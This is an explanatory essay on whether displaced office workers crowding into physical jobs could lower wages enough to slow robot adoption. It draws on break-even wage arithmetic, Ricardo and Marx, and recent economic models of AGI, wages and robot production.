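# Whether cheap human labor could undercut robots and slow the automation of physical work

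## How wages and machine costs decide who does physical work

Physical work, such as laying bricks, picking fruit, wiring a house or lifting a patient out of bed, can't be done remotely through a computer the way desk work can. Employers automate a physical job when a machine can do it for less than it costs to pay a person. Low pay can therefore delay automation even where a working machine exists. Economists have discussed this effect since the early nineteenth century, and AI has given it new importance. If AI takes over desk work first, people who lose those jobs may crowd into physical ones and accept lower pay, making robots harder to sell.

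So far AI has moved faster through desk work than through physical work. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared the tasks language models could speed up in theory with the tasks people were using Claude for. The models could help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90% in office and administrative jobs, but people were using Claude for only 33% of the computing tasks. The Decoder reported that 30% of workers in the study had no coverage, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders. Use of one company's model is a rough measure, and it leaves out robots. Robots struggle with household tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its figure from Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. Physical Intelligence, a robotics lab, attributes the gap between desk work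 and physical work to evolution. Our ancestors handled objects every day and almost never did calculus, so hand skills feel easy to us but are hard to build into a machine.

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) model an economy with an intelligence sector, whose tasks need no body, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual jobs. Workers move freely between the two. Because AI gets cheaper much faster than physical equipment does, machines take over intelligence tasks first and people shift toward the physical sector. In the baseline simulation, wages rise at first because everyone gains from cheaper intelligence, then fall as more workers crowd into fewer kinds of task. But if the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages in the model keep rising throughout automation and then level off.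 Crowding is therefore a reason to expect lower pay in physical work, though it doesn't guarantee it.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) identifies a similar turning point, at which AI has lowered pay for cognitive work so much relative to manual work that cognitive workers do better by looking for manual jobs. Even before that point, some people are leaving office work for teaching, health care and the trades, as Yoder (2026) described in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*. Such moves would have to become very common before they lowered plumbers' pay.

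### The break-even wage

The break-even wage is the hourly cost of a human worker at which a machine would cost the same to do the same work. The machine is cheaper only when human labor costs more than that.

**Break-even wage = yearly cost of the machine ÷ (hours worked per year × relative throughput)**

The yearly cost covers the purchase price spread over the machine's life, plus upkeep, power, software and the pay of whoever supervises it. The hours worked are the machine's utilization, meaning the time it spends each year doing useful work. Relative throughput is how much the machine gets done in an hour as a fraction of what a person gets done. (A fuller sum would add interest on the purchase price and the cost of mistakes.)

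A hypothetical machine that costs $60,000 a year, runs for 4,000 hours and works at half a person's pace does as much in a year as a person does in 2,000 hours. Dividing $60,000 by 2,000 gives a break-even wage of $30 an hour, so an employer whose workers cost $35 an hour would save $10,000 a year by using the machine.

If the cost of a worker falls to $10 an hour, the same 2,000 hours of human work cost $20,000. An employer who bought the machine anyway would lose $40,000 a year, even though it works as well as before. To break even, the machine would have to cost a third as much or work three times as fast, which is 1.5 times a person's speed. Running it longer would not be enough, because even at 8,760 hours, every hour of the year, it would break even only if a worker cost about $13.70 an hour.

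Robots can make up for much of their slowness by working longer hours. In *Models Matter* (2026), an engineering paper on training robots for tasks that involve contact, one arm running 24 hours a day does about 75% of what a person does in an eight-hour shift. The arm works at about a quarter of the human pace but runs three times as long.

### Why low pay is not the same as cheap work

Unit labor cost is what an employer pays for labor per unit of output. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it as total compensation divided by output, or equivalently as hourly compensation divided by output per hour. Compensation includes wages, paid leave, the employer's Social Security contributions and the employer's share of private health insurance, so a worker whose wage is $10 an hour costs the employer more than $10 an hour.

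Suppose one packer costs $10 an hour and fills 20 boxes, while another costs $30 and fills 90. The lower-paid packer costs more per box, at 50 cents in labor compared with about 33 cents for the higher-paid one.

Worker productivity affects the break-even wage because relative throughput compares the machine with the people who would actually do the job. If the $10 workers are half as productive as the $30 workers, the hypothetical machine matches the $10 workers' pace, and its break-even wage against them is $15 rather than $30. The $10 workers still undercut the machine, but by much less than the pay gap suggests. A former accountant in the first month of roofing may earn a low wage but work so slowly that each roof is expensive. Training would narrow the productivity gap, and so might AI-directed human labor, in which people do physical work under detailed, real-time instruction from AI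 systems.

### Three ways cheap labor can slow automation

The most direct effect of low wages is that firms do not buy machines that already exist, as in the example at $10 an hour. Higher wages should lead firms to buy more machines, and there is modern evidence that they do. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, found that a 10% rise in the minimum wage raised robot adoption in American manufacturing by roughly 8%. Historians still argue over whether low wages kept the spinning jenny out of France and India. This kind of delay is easy to reverse, because firms buy the machine when wages rise or its price falls.

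Over time, cheap labor also discourages people from inventing and improving labor-saving machines, because nobody would buy them. This is part of the idea of induced innovation, which also holds that expensive labor encourages such invention. The economist John Hicks stated the idea in 1932, when he called a change in relative prices "a spur to invention" aimed at saving whatever had become expensive. Lost invention slows automation for longer than lost sales do, because firms can't buy a machine that nobody developed, even after wages recover.

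Cheap labor slows automation only under a condition, which Acemoglu (2010) worked out in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* High wages make saving labor more attractive, but they also discourage innovation by cutting firms' profits and shrinking the workforce that could use a new tool. The net effect depends on how the technology changes the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more worker. Scarce labor speeds up innovation if better technology lowers the marginal product of labor, which Acemoglu calls strongly labor-saving technology, and slows it if better technology raises it, which he calls strongly labor-complementary. He finds that technology tends to be labor-saving in models where machines take over tasks that people used to do, which is roughly what robots do.

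The result also applies in reverse, when labor is cheap. Low wages would discourage work on a robot that replaces a warehouse picker, but they could well encourage work on a headset that makes each picker more productive, because more pickers would mean a larger market for it. Cheap labor may therefore affect the kind of technology engineers build as much as the amount.

Finally, firms can go back from machines to manual labor. Acemoglu cites the historian Mark Elvin's suggestion that a sophisticated wheel for spinning hemp, in use in fourteenth-century China, later fell out of use, and did not spread to cotton, largely because Chinese labor was so cheap. Wages have to fall further to make a firm abandon a machine it owns than to stop it from buying one, because the owner has already spent the purchase price. Suppose that $45,000 of the hypothetical machine's $60,000 a year is the purchase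 price spread over its life, and $15,000 is the cost of running it. A firm without the machine will not buy one unless workers cost $30 an hour or more. A firm that already has one, and cannot resell it, compares wages only with the $15,000, so it keeps the machine running until workers cost less than $7.50 an hour. At $10 an hour, firms would stop buying the machine but keep running the ones they have. Firms probably return to manual labor mostly by letting machines wear out and not replacing them.

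### Ricardo and Marx on machines and cheap labor

The English economist David Ricardo stated the basic rule in a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He wrote that machinery and labor are "in constant competition" and that employers often cannot use a machine until labor becomes more expensive. He argued that as population and capital grow, food becomes harder to produce, so its price rises and wages have to follow. The price of machines does not rise with wages, so a growing share of new investment goes into machinery.

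Ricardo inferred that countries with cheap food, such as America, had cheaper labor and so less reason to mechanize than England. The historian H. J. Habakkuk, whom Acemoglu quotes, argued in 1962 that nineteenth-century American labor was more expensive than British labor, and that this pushed American manufacturers to install machines faster. Habakkuk's argument supports Ricardo's rule that cheap labor slows mechanization, but contradicts his American example.

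Ricardo had believed that workers who lost their jobs to machines would soon find others at the same pay, but in the same chapter he wrote that they might not. In his example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages and one year has half the workers build a machine. At the end of the year the capitalist is exactly as rich as before, but more of the wealth is in the machine and only £5,500 is left for the next year's wages. Ricardo added that such changes are gradual in practice, and that later savings would re-employ at least some of the displaced workers.

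In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx argued that machines in some branches of industry create a surplus of workers in others. Pay in those other branches then falls below what it takes to support a worker, and such low pay keeps machinery out. Today's argument is almost the same, with AI in place of the machines and physical work in place of the other branches.

Marx described English employers who used cheap labor instead of machines or horses. They did not use an American stone-breaking machine because the laborers who broke stones earned so little that the machine would have raised costs. Women sometimes hauled canal boats in place of horses. Marx wrote that a horse had a known cost, while the cost of maintaining a woman of the surplus population was "below all calculation". Mine owners turned to machinery only after the law barred women and children under ten from the mines. Marx chose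 these cases to indict employers, and he gives no estimate of how much machinery low pay kept out overall. They do show that low pay can keep machinery out, and that a legal limit on cheap labor can end this effect.

### Three views of what cheap labor will do to robots

The argument that cheap labor could slow automation becomes more serious if AI advances to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all work a person can do remotely. It also becomes more serious in a takeoff, a period in which advanced AI speeds up technical progress and economic growth far beyond today's rates. How far pay could fall during a takeoff depends on the wage floor, the lowest pay at which people are willing or allowed to work. Living costs, other sources of income or the law can set this floor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a case in which AI labor grows faster than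 factories and infrastructure can, and wages fall below subsistence. People could not keep working for such pay unless savings, family or public money made up the difference.

One view is that cheap labor will slow the adoption of robots. If AGI takes over office work, pay for physical work will drop toward the wage floor, and robots that would have sold well when workers earned $30 an hour will find few buyers. This would slow takeoff wherever growth depends on building things. Another view is that robots will undercut any wage people can live on. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot, and that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker could pay for itself in six weeks. At $10 an hour it would take about eighteen weeks, which is still a bargain. Both estimates assume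 that every hour of robot work replaces a full hour of human work.

The remaining view is that robots are held back by ability rather than price. Human workers can do a wide variety of tasks and learn new ones on the job, as Understanding AI points out, and nobody has yet given robots the same capacity. In the formula, this means a very low relative throughput. At a twentieth of a person's pace, the hypothetical machine would break even only against a wage of $300 an hour, so cutting a worker's pay from $30 to $10 would not change who got the job. How long that will last is hard to judge. In Scientific American's interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a man who challenged robots with a list of everyday tasks they could not yet do says he saw them succeed within months. He also says that touch sensors remain far behind cameras, and that nobody yet knows how a robot should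 find the keys in a pocket.

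## The view that cheap labor will hold robots back

The argument that cheap labor will hold robots back has five steps:

1. AI takes over desk work before robots take over physical work.
2. People who lose desk jobs move into physical ones.
3. Pay for physical work falls.
4. Robots then have to beat a lower price.
5. Firms buy fewer robots and spend less on developing better ones.

AI is already further along in desk work than in physical work, and lower pay for physical work would lower the price a robot must beat. It is less certain that enough people will move from desk jobs to physical ones, that their arrival will push pay down, and that pay will stay low long enough to change what firms buy and build. Economists have modeled the fall in pay in some detail, but the model that best fits this argument does not include robots.

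### Whether displaced workers will move

In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation cannot lower pay unless the share of workers in intelligence jobs falls. (Their article for a general audience, *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, has this backwards and warns of a rise in that share.) They cite estimates by Hampole and colleagues from early 2025, in which demand for workers fell in jobs exposed to AI but rose overall. Physical occupations such as food preparation and serving lost employment share because firms that did not use AI grew more slowly. So people were not yet crowding into physical work, and according to the model, automation should have been raising pay. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these estimates are a baseline more than a forecast.

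Kording and Marinescu also assume in their model that all workers are alike and can change sectors at no cost, and they list both assumptions as limitations. In practice, becoming a licensed electrician takes years, while starting in a warehouse takes perhaps a few days. Displaced office workers would therefore probably crowd first into jobs that need little training, such as cleaning, delivery and some kinds of care.

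The economist Trammell shows that when people cannot switch between kinds of labor, automation can raise pay for one kind and lower it for another. In the model from *Too fast to adjust* (2026), a faster inflow of retrained workers at first lowers pay in the sector they enter. Pay can later end up higher than with a slower inflow if the faster inflow drives enough people out of that sector.

AI-directed human labor could also make the move easier. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger made a similar point in Quartz's *Robots don't have to take over jobs*. When a machine does part of a job, the worker needs fewer skills and so becomes cheaper to hire, perhaps cheaper than a machine that could do the whole job. Firms can then stop at partial automation because they have "cheap human labor to complement the partial automation". This would strengthen the argument, since more people could do the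 work and firms could pay each of them less.

### How pay can rise and then fall

Kording and Marinescu's central idea is what they call intelligence saturation, in which adding intelligence to a fixed amount of physical equipment and labor helps less and less. In their general article, they give the example of a baseball batter who could not hit every ball even with an infinitely smart brain, because some balls are out of reach.

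In the model, the economy combines physical output (P) and intelligence output (I) into total output (Y):

**Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

Here τ is the weight of the physical sector, and ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). This elasticity measures how readily buyers swap one kind of output for the other when their relative price changes. At the baseline elasticity of 0.6, a 10% rise in the relative price of physical output would lead buyers to cut their ratio of physical to intelligence output by only about 6%. An elasticity below 1 makes the two sectors complements, so however much AI the economy adds, total output approaches a ceiling that depends on the physical sector.

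People and physical capital (tools, buildings and vehicles) produce physical output, while people and AI produce intelligence output. As automation lets AI take over a larger share of the intelligence tasks, workers move between the two sectors until wages are the same in both.

This affects pay in two ways. The scale effect raises it, because more intelligence output makes each hour of physical work more valuable. A restaurant with better marketing and purchasing gets more out of each cook. The reallocation effect lowers it, because people who move into physical work have to share a fixed stock of equipment, and each extra person adds less. At the baseline values, the equations reduce to a short formula:

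**Pay = constant × (total output ÷ share of workers in physical jobs)^1.67**

The exponent is 1 ÷ 0.6. Suppose automation raises the physical share of the workforce from 30% to 33%, a 10% increase. Pay then rises by nearly 8% if total output grows by 15%, but falls by about 7.5% if output grows by only 5%.

Kording and Marinescu took some of their baseline values from published estimates and chose others to illustrate a point.

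| What the value describes | Baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between physical and intelligence output | 0.6 | Estimates for capital and labor in US manufacturing |
| Elasticity between capital and labor in the physical sector | 0.6 | The same estimates |
| Elasticity between AI and workers in the intelligence sector | 2.2 | Estimates for similar physical goods |
| Returns to scale in the intelligence sector | 0.94 | Estimates for professional services |
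| Physical capital, with the labor force set at 1 | 1.38 | 4.6 units per physical worker, with 30% of workers in physical jobs |
| AI capital | 9 | Chosen so that AI is abundant |
| Weight of capital in physical output | 0.70 | Chosen to show pay rising and then falling |
| Weight of the physical sector in total output (τ) | 0.20 | Chosen to show pay rising and then falling |

With these values, pay in the model rises by about a third as AI takes over the first 40% or so of intelligence tasks, then falls by about a fifth by the time AI does them all, ending slightly above where it started. But Kording and Marinescu suggest that computers had already automated around 14% of intelligence work by 2018. At 14%, pay in the model is already close to its peak, and full automation would cut it by about 18% from there, taking a $30 wage to a little under $25.

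The last two rows of the table matter because the hump depends on values that Kording and Marinescu picked to show one. If the physical sector's weight is 0.35 instead of 0.20, pay rises all the way through automation. The elasticity between the two sectors matters as much. At 0.5, workers end up better paid than they would be without automation, and at 0.9, much worse paid. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. It depends on things like how often a video lesson or a chatbot can replace a teacher or a shop assistant.

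The rise and fall in pay also comes from holding the stock of AI and physical capital fixed while automation proceeds. Doubling physical capital raises the peak because workers have more to work with. When the stock of AI doubles every 24 months and automation takes five years, pay rises more slowly than with six-month doublings but does not fall. The fall returned only when Kording and Marinescu combined this slower AI growth with an elasticity of 1.33, which makes the two sectors substitutes. Their work therefore supports the claim that displaced people move into physical jobs, but in their model pay then falls only under particular conditions.

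### What the model assumes about robots

Kording and Marinescu assume that firms cannot profitably replace physical workers with machines, citing the slow fall in robot prices. By their figures, the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025 (in 2015 dollars), and the decline is slowing. By contrast, the price of AI for a given task has been halving roughly every six months.

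Because of this assumption, the model excludes robots from the beginning, so it cannot show that cheap labor keeps them out. It does help estimate how long the delay could be, though. A drop in robot prices from $100,000 to $20,000 over 30 years is a fall of about 5% a year. At that rate, robot prices would make up for an 18% fall in pay in about four years, which is a real but modest delay. It would take longer if the price decline keeps slowing. Making up for a drop in pay from $30 to $10 an hour would take about 20 years at the same rate.

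Kording and Marinescu suggest relabeling the two sectors as a human domain and a machine domain if robots did become able to do physical work profitably. Workers would then crowd into the tasks left in the human domain. Kording and Marinescu think machines would be unlikely to take every task, given the cost of complex robots and the prospect of regulation.

### When AI workers multiply faster than everything else

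A larger fall in pay is possible if AI adds workers much faster than the economy adds tools for them. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett 2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, starts from a standard production function, Y = A × L^a × K^b, where L is labor, K is capital, A is the level of technology, and a and b are fractions. In a competitive market, pay equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because a is less than 1, pay falls as L rises if A and K stay the same.

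Suppose a is 0.6 and AI multiplies the effective number of workers by ten. If nothing else changes, pay falls by about 60%. If capital also grows tenfold and a + b = 1, pay does not change. Barnett expects at least some forms of capital to lag. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railroad network would be a huge project.

Barnett's argument supports the case for cheap labor less than it first seems to. In the essay, AGI can do physical tasks as well as remote ones, so pay for physical work falls because machines are already doing it. Barnett also expects faster technical progress to raise pay for many years first, possibly until well after AGI is in wide use. Barnett expects pay to fall below what a person needs to live on only later, as innovation runs into physical limits and land and energy become scarce. By then robots would have had a long time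 to improve.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the argument more closely. It ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking on two legs over uneven ground takes a lot. At any time, machines can do every task below some threshold, and only people can do the rest. As the threshold rises, the same stock of machines has to cover more tasks while people crowd into fewer. Pay rises at first because the economy gets more productive, but later falls, possibly long before machines can do everything.

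The turning point depends on capital. Workers stay scarce, and well paid, as long as

**capital ÷ labor > automated share of tasks ÷ remaining share of tasks**

The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor and machines that can do 61% of tasks. If capital did not grow, labor would stop being scarce once machines could do about 82% of tasks. In an example with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that substitute poorly for one another, pay keeps rising until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then falls by about 85%. That would cut a $30 hourly wage to $4.50, which few people in rich countries could live on.

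Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

- **Business as usual:** machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and pay rises with it.
- **AGI in 20 years:** pay grows slightly, then collapses before full automation. Output eventually grows by 18% a year.
- **AGI in five years:** pay collapses after about three years.
- **A burst of automation:** machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Pay collapses much as in the five-year case, then starts to grow again around year nine, once the economy has built enough capital.

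The burst of automation is the closest match to a world in which AI takes over office work while people keep the physical jobs. It also formalizes the idea that cheap labor holds machines back. After pay collapses, people do some tasks that machines could do, because there are too few machines to do them all. Automating one more task then adds nothing to output, so firms would have little reason to develop a machine for it.

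The same model shows how this effect could stay weak. When pay collapses, it falls only to what a unit of capital earns. People then match machines on price without undercutting them, so investors still earn a good return from building more machines, and output can grow by 18% a year in the AGI scenarios even though pay is low. However, Korinek and Suh treat all capital as interchangeable, as if a factory building or a delivery van could turn into a robot at no cost. With less flexible capital, people would probably keep doing automatable tasks for longer.

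Trammell doubts that models like Korinek and Suh's can predict how low pay would go. To find where pay settles when machines can fully replace people, Korinek and Suh fit a production function to today's economy, then change one parameter until machines and people are perfect substitutes while holding another fixed. Trammell points out that nothing justifies holding that particular parameter fixed, and that other choices give arbitrarily different levels of pay.

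Trammell also finds that even full automation lowers pay across the economy only under certain conditions. This can happen if robots become very close substitutes for people while something else, such as land, is in short supply, so that each extra robot or worker adds less. It can also happen if investors move their money out of the tools that make workers productive and into machines that work without them. But Trammell notes that if a single industry doubles in size while the rest of the economy stays the same, its products usually get cheaper and its workers earn less. This gives the crowding argument a firmer basis than the claim that AI will lower all wages, because people would be crowding into particular kinds of work.

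### Comparative advantage, and why robots are different from skilled people

Some people argue that human labor will keep its value even if machines are better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each worker does the work that requires giving up the least other production. Suppose a robot can produce $100 an hour assembling servers or $20 an hour cleaning offices, and a person can produce $10 an hour cleaning and almost nothing assembling. The robot is the better cleaner, but every hour it spends cleaning means $100 less server production, so it is better to leave the cleaning to the person.

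Defenders of this view also see a precedent in the past three centuries, when population growth, cities and global trade put less skilled workers into competition with vastly more people who were better at every task. The less skilled workers' pay still rose, they argue, because highly skilled people had limited time and spent it on other work.

The reply is that robots, unlike skilled people, can be copied. It takes decades to raise and train a surgeon, who has only 24 hours in a day. Robot software takes minutes to copy, and factories can build more robot bodies. Suppose another robot costs $4 an hour to own and run and cleans twice as much per hour as a person. Firms will keep building robots until some are available for cleaning, and then nobody will pay a person more than the break-even wage of $2 an hour to do the same job.

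Barnett makes the more basic point that comparative advantage shows only that people gain from trading, not that they earn enough to buy food.

Comparative advantage gives the cheap-labor view some support while robots are scarce, because it makes sense to put robots where they earn the most and leave the rest of the physical work to people. As robots become plentiful, their cost sets a ceiling on human pay. How long robots stay scarce depends on how fast factories can build them.

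### Why a building boom could raise pay instead

The main objection to the claim that pay will fall is that an AI boom would need a great many people to do physical work. Binder expects AGI to set off a rush to build robots, chips and automated factories. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, idle factories would start up again, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and that robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. People would have to do much of the work of this expansion because the robots would not exist yet.

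If the boom raised pay, labor costs would encourage the use of robots instead of holding it back. A machine that breaks even at $30 an hour saves money when workers cost $60. Binder does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the arithmetic. The effect would be smaller than the pay rise suggests, because the boom would also raise the price of the machinery that goes into robots. If pay and machinery prices both doubled, robots would be no more attractive than before.

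Evidence from the skilled trades in 2026 fits the boom better than the crowding story. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reported that data center projects were raising demand and wages for skilled trades and worsening construction labor shortages. In *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026), a Google manager said that hundreds of thousands of such jobs were open across the United States. Google needs these workers, so it benefits when more people train for the trades. In December, *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that skilled trades pay was rising faster than homebuilding pay in states with a data center boom.

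Even with this evidence, pay could be rising in the licensed trades while falling in warehouses and cleaning. Data centers need electricians and pipefitters, and an office worker who loses a job cannot become one within a month. A theoretical model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) has a similar split. Workers whom AI can replace lose pay during the transition because the jobs that AI production creates for them do not make up for the ones it destroys. If they cannot move into AI production at all, their pay keeps falling.

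### What decides which way pay goes

The pay formula from Kording and Marinescu's model gives a rough way to compare the two forces. Suppose 30% of workers have physical jobs and a tenth of the whole workforce moves in from offices. The physical workforce grows by a third, so total output also has to grow by a third to keep pay level. An economy growing at 4% a year needs about seven years to do that. If the move takes only three years, pay falls by about 25%. If output grows by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, less than two years is enough. (The formula already counts any new equipment that firms buy for people to use, because the equipment raises total output.)

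Demand for physical labor also depends on the type of growth. Growth from building data centers, factories and houses needs people on site, at least until robots can do the work. Growth that comes mostly from better software, or from online services that replace visits to a shop or a clinic, needs far fewer. In Kording and Marinescu's model, making it easier to substitute virtual for physical products raises output at high levels of automation but lowers pay. Partly for this reason, they recommend investing in physical capital, which raises the productivity of people who move into physical work.

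The effect of cheap labor on robots may depend most on whether office layoffs or the construction boom comes first. If companies replace office workers quickly and investment in buildings and power lags behind, robot makers will compete with cheap human labor just when their machines are new and expensive. If the construction boom comes first, they will sell to employers who cannot find enough workers at any reasonable wage, and early sales will help pay for better machines. The skilled trades in 2026 look like the second case. A large wave of office layoffs would change that, as would a sudden halt to data center construction, which would put electricians out of work too.

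## The view that robots will undercut any wage people can live on

Pay for physical work can fall only so far, because workers have to eat and pay rent. The cost of robot work has a limit too, but it may be much lower. Some people therefore think that, although displaced office workers may push pay down for a while, robot work will eventually cost less than any wage a person could live on.

The argument starts with the supply of workers and robots. Binder writes that "you cannot manufacture new workers", however cheap machines become. But factories can keep making robots, so the price of an hour of robot work should fall toward the cost of building and running the robot.

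RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts how new technologies displace old ones, takes the argument furthest. Its *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) predicts that robot labor will cost well under $10 an hour when it enters the market, less than $1 before 2035 and less than 10 cents before 2045. A robot that costs $10,000 over its life and runs 22 hours a day for five years works about 40,000 hours, at 25 cents an hour before power and upkeep. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, also expects robots to cost less than $1 an hour eventually. But that estimate is for robots that can truly replace a person, and Todd says robots in early 2025 barely had the dexterity of a toddler.

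### Binder's payback sum

Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks. Each hour the robot works saves the employer $30 in wages, so it recovers its price after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it works all 168 hours of each week.

If pay falls by 90%, to $3 an hour, the same robot needs 10,000 hours, or about 60 weeks of non-stop work, to pay for itself. That is still a good investment if the robot lasts three years, as Todd assumes. Over three years of non-stop work, it would break even at a wage of about $1.14 an hour.

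The result depends on the robot costing $30,000, running nonstop, working as fast as a person and needing no paid AI to control it. The table shows the result under other assumptions. In every case, the robot lasts three years and has no upkeep costs.

| Assumption changed | Payback at $30 an hour | Payback at $3 an hour | Break-even wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks | 60 weeks | $1.14 |
| Robot costs $100,000 | 20 weeks | 3.8 years | $3.81 |
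| Robot works 2,000 hours a year | 26 weeks | 5 years | $5.00 |
| Robot works at a quarter of human pace | 24 weeks | 4.6 years | $4.57 |
| AI control costs $10 an hour | 9 weeks | Never | $11.14 |
| All four | Never | Never | $107 |

If any one of the assumptions fails, a robot replacing $30-an-hour labor still pays for itself within half a year, but one replacing $3-an-hour labor wears out before it has earned back its price. A robot that worked only one shift a day would probably last longer than three years, which would help.

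Binder bases the $30,000 figure on a humanoid's parts, which are much like those in a car. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Tesla's reported target for its adult-sized Optimus is $20,000. The $100,000 in the table is Todd's figure for humanoids in early 2025.

A robot can work non-stop only if its employer has work for it at all hours. Working every hour of the year would cover the hours of more than four full-time jobs. A warehouse may have that much work in one place, but a school kitchen does not. Some robots are also slower than people. The robot arm in the engineering paper on contact tasks worked at about a quarter of a person's speed.

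The cost of running the AI that controls a robot matters most where wages are low. Binder says it is hard to price AI labor that does not exist yet, but expects that even if the first AGI cost as much as a human worker, it would cost a fraction of that within a year. Todd estimates that a robot might process 180,000 tokens an hour (tokens are the small chunks of text or video that a model handles), which would have cost about $10 on OpenAI's most expensive model in early 2025. Todd also assumes that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which would cut the $10 to a little over $3 after one year and about $1 after two. So the cost of control could make a robot uncompetitive with a $3-an-hour worker at first, but it is likely to fall faster than the robot's other costs, unless better robots need much more computing.

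### How soon factories could build enough robots

It would be some years before factories could build "any number" of robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. They find that the tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Even if robot makers bought the entire current supply, they would have enough of the scarcest types for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

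Denain and Rivière then suppose that a breakthrough sets off a rush of demand at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Working non-stop at human pace, 3 million robots would do the work of about 13 million full-time employees, while billions of people do physical work.

Todd's estimate is far higher, at about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The world's car factories make about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year, and Todd assumes that they could make half that weight in 80-kilogram robots. But the weight of cars a factory makes is a poor guide to the supply of precision gears, so the lower estimate seems safer for the first few years. Todd notes that if car factories could not convert, output would have to double every year for 17 years to get from 10,000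 robots to a billion. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects the move from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots to take 10 to 20 years.

Denain and Rivière's figures all leave out robots that help build other robots, which would speed up production later. Until then, robot makers could charge what scarce robots are worth to buyers, which may be far more than $30,000, and people would still do most physical work.

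### Restrepo's cap on pay

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens to pay once AGI can do every task and computing power keeps growing. In this model, an hour of human work on a task is equivalent to α units of compute, and each unit of compute is worth A, the value of what it could produce elsewhere. For physical work, Restrepo treats compute as a bundle that includes energy. Employers won't pay a person more than the value of the machine resources that could do the same work, so:

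**Pay ≤ A × α**

If a robot takes two hours to clean the windows that a person cleans in one, and an hour of robot time is worth $4 in other work, a window cleaner can earn at most $8 an hour. This cap is similar to the break-even wage, except that it values robot time by what it could earn elsewhere. The cap is high while robots are scarce and falls as they become more common.

The cap also applies to jobs that no machine does. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and crafts. Growth requires more bottleneck work but not more supplementary work. In this model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. But machines may never take over some of the supplementary work, because so many people are available to do it that their pay is too low for automation to be worth the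 compute.

Pay can be capped without being low. Restrepo proves that workers as a group end up earning more than they did before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive market has to pay them at least that much. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone also needs farmland and robot factories can outbid it for the land. Individual workers can also still lose pay. Where computing power is plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, pay for a skill drops suddenly when machines master its last task.

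Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* also has wages rising in the simplest models, because people's bodies would work as well as ever and robots would probably not be better than people at everything by the same margin. So cheap robots alone would not push pay below what people can live on. Something people have to buy, most likely land or whatever depends on it, would also have to stay expensive while their pay fell. Barnett thinks pay will probably fall below subsistence eventually, and in January 2025 put the chance at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

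### The wage floor and the working horse

In an economy with only human workers, pay cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and the resulting labor shortage would push pay back up. Barnett points out that AGI would prevent this recovery, because machines would replace the missing workers. The lowest possible cost of labor would then be the cost of powering a machine. Todd estimates that an Optimus robot uses about 3 cents' worth of electricity an hour. At the same price per unit of energy, the food a person eats in a day contains about 25 cents' worth, but groceries cost many times as much.

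Working horses also had a minimum cost of upkeep, and RethinkX compares today's workers to them: "this time, we humans are the horses". A farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), and it had to eat whether or not there was work. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from 26.7 million in 1918 to about 3 million by 1960.

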